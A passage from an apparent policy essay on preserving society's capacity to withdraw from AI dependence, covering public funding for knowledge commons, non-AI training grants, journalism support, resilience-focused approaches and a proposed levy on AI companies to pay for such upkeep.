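In the two-period example, deployment is worth 17 if society can withdraw a harmful product and 5 if it cannot, while waiting to learn is worth 7. Society could therefore spend up to 10 on keeping withdrawal possible before waiting became the better choice. A one-in-six chance of being able to withdraw is enough to make deployment as good as waiting. Much public upkeep helps keep withdrawal possible, because a country can stop relying on an AI system only if it still has people who can do the work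 and records they can learn from.

To maintain shared knowledge, a government could fund editors, public forums and open repositories. In the knowledge-collapse model, a few dedicated contributors are enough to keep the stock of knowledge from falling to zero. Gans suggests paying people to produce writing that AI discourages and that future models will need for training. He also proposes a digital library of records with unalterable time stamps, so that people could later tell genuine documents from AI-made forgeries. Such a library is a poor candidate for delay because it has to exist before the forgeries do.

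The government could also give grants for training without AI. In the earlier example of a law firm, practice that costs $10,000 gives a junior lawyer a skill worth $16,000, but she may be unable to afford it. A $10,000 grant would produce a net gain of $6,000 if she would not otherwise have practised. But if two in three recipients would have practised anyway, the government spends $30,000 for each additional lawyer trained. If raising each dollar of tax also wastes 20 cents, the waste is $6,000, which cancels the gain. Grants should go to training that would probably not happen without them.

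Journalism is harder for governments to support, because a newspaper that depends on ministers for money may be reluctant to criticise them. Tax credits that any qualifying newsroom can claim give officials less discretion than grants do, although someone still has to define who qualifies.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more broadly for strengthening society against AI's harms. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want several defences, of which making the models safe is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to be central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise observes that many existing approaches focus on changing what AI systems can do or how developers release them, and recommends building society's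 ability to adapt.

Resilience suits hard-to-measure harms because the same investment can help against several causes. Doctors who can work without AI are useful in a cyberattack, a power cut or a dispute with a supplier, even if fears of deskilling turn out to be exaggerated.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy time, but argue that protecting the status quo for its own sake blocks progress and that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their warning is useful for public upkeep, because money spent on reviving Stack Overflow as it was in 2016 could be wasted if programmers now prefer another way of sharing what they know.

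The difficulty is getting governments to pay for resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* opposes sweeping restrictions on what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to make this investment. One likely reason is that voters rarely notice when a loss has been prevented.

### Who should pay?

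If the state maintains forums and skills out of general taxes, the public pays for damage that AI companies may have caused. This gives the companies no new reason to avoid the damage, and they might take less care if they expect the state to repair it.

Pearce (2026), in *The idiot’s case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*, suggests taxing the AI industry through tokens, AI licences or the energy that data centres use, and spending the money on employment tax credits and other support for human knowledge work. He wants the subsidy to support jobs because news publishers are in conflict with their journalists over how much work to give to AI.

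A government can base the rate of such a levy on the cost of the programme, without estimating the damage. If upkeep costs $2 billion a year and AI companies have annual sales of $100 billion, a 2% levy on sales would cover it. Companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, which is reasonable if those customers benefit from AI while weakening something that everyone uses.

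A flat levy does not reward a company for doing less harm. The maker of an AI tutor that gives hints would pay the same 2% as the maker of one that supplies finished answers, so a government that wants better tutors would still need a design standard or a duty to test them. The levy also takes time to pass, and the experienced doctors and forum contributors it is meant to support may leave before then. The government could start a small programme from general taxes and recover the cost from the industry later.
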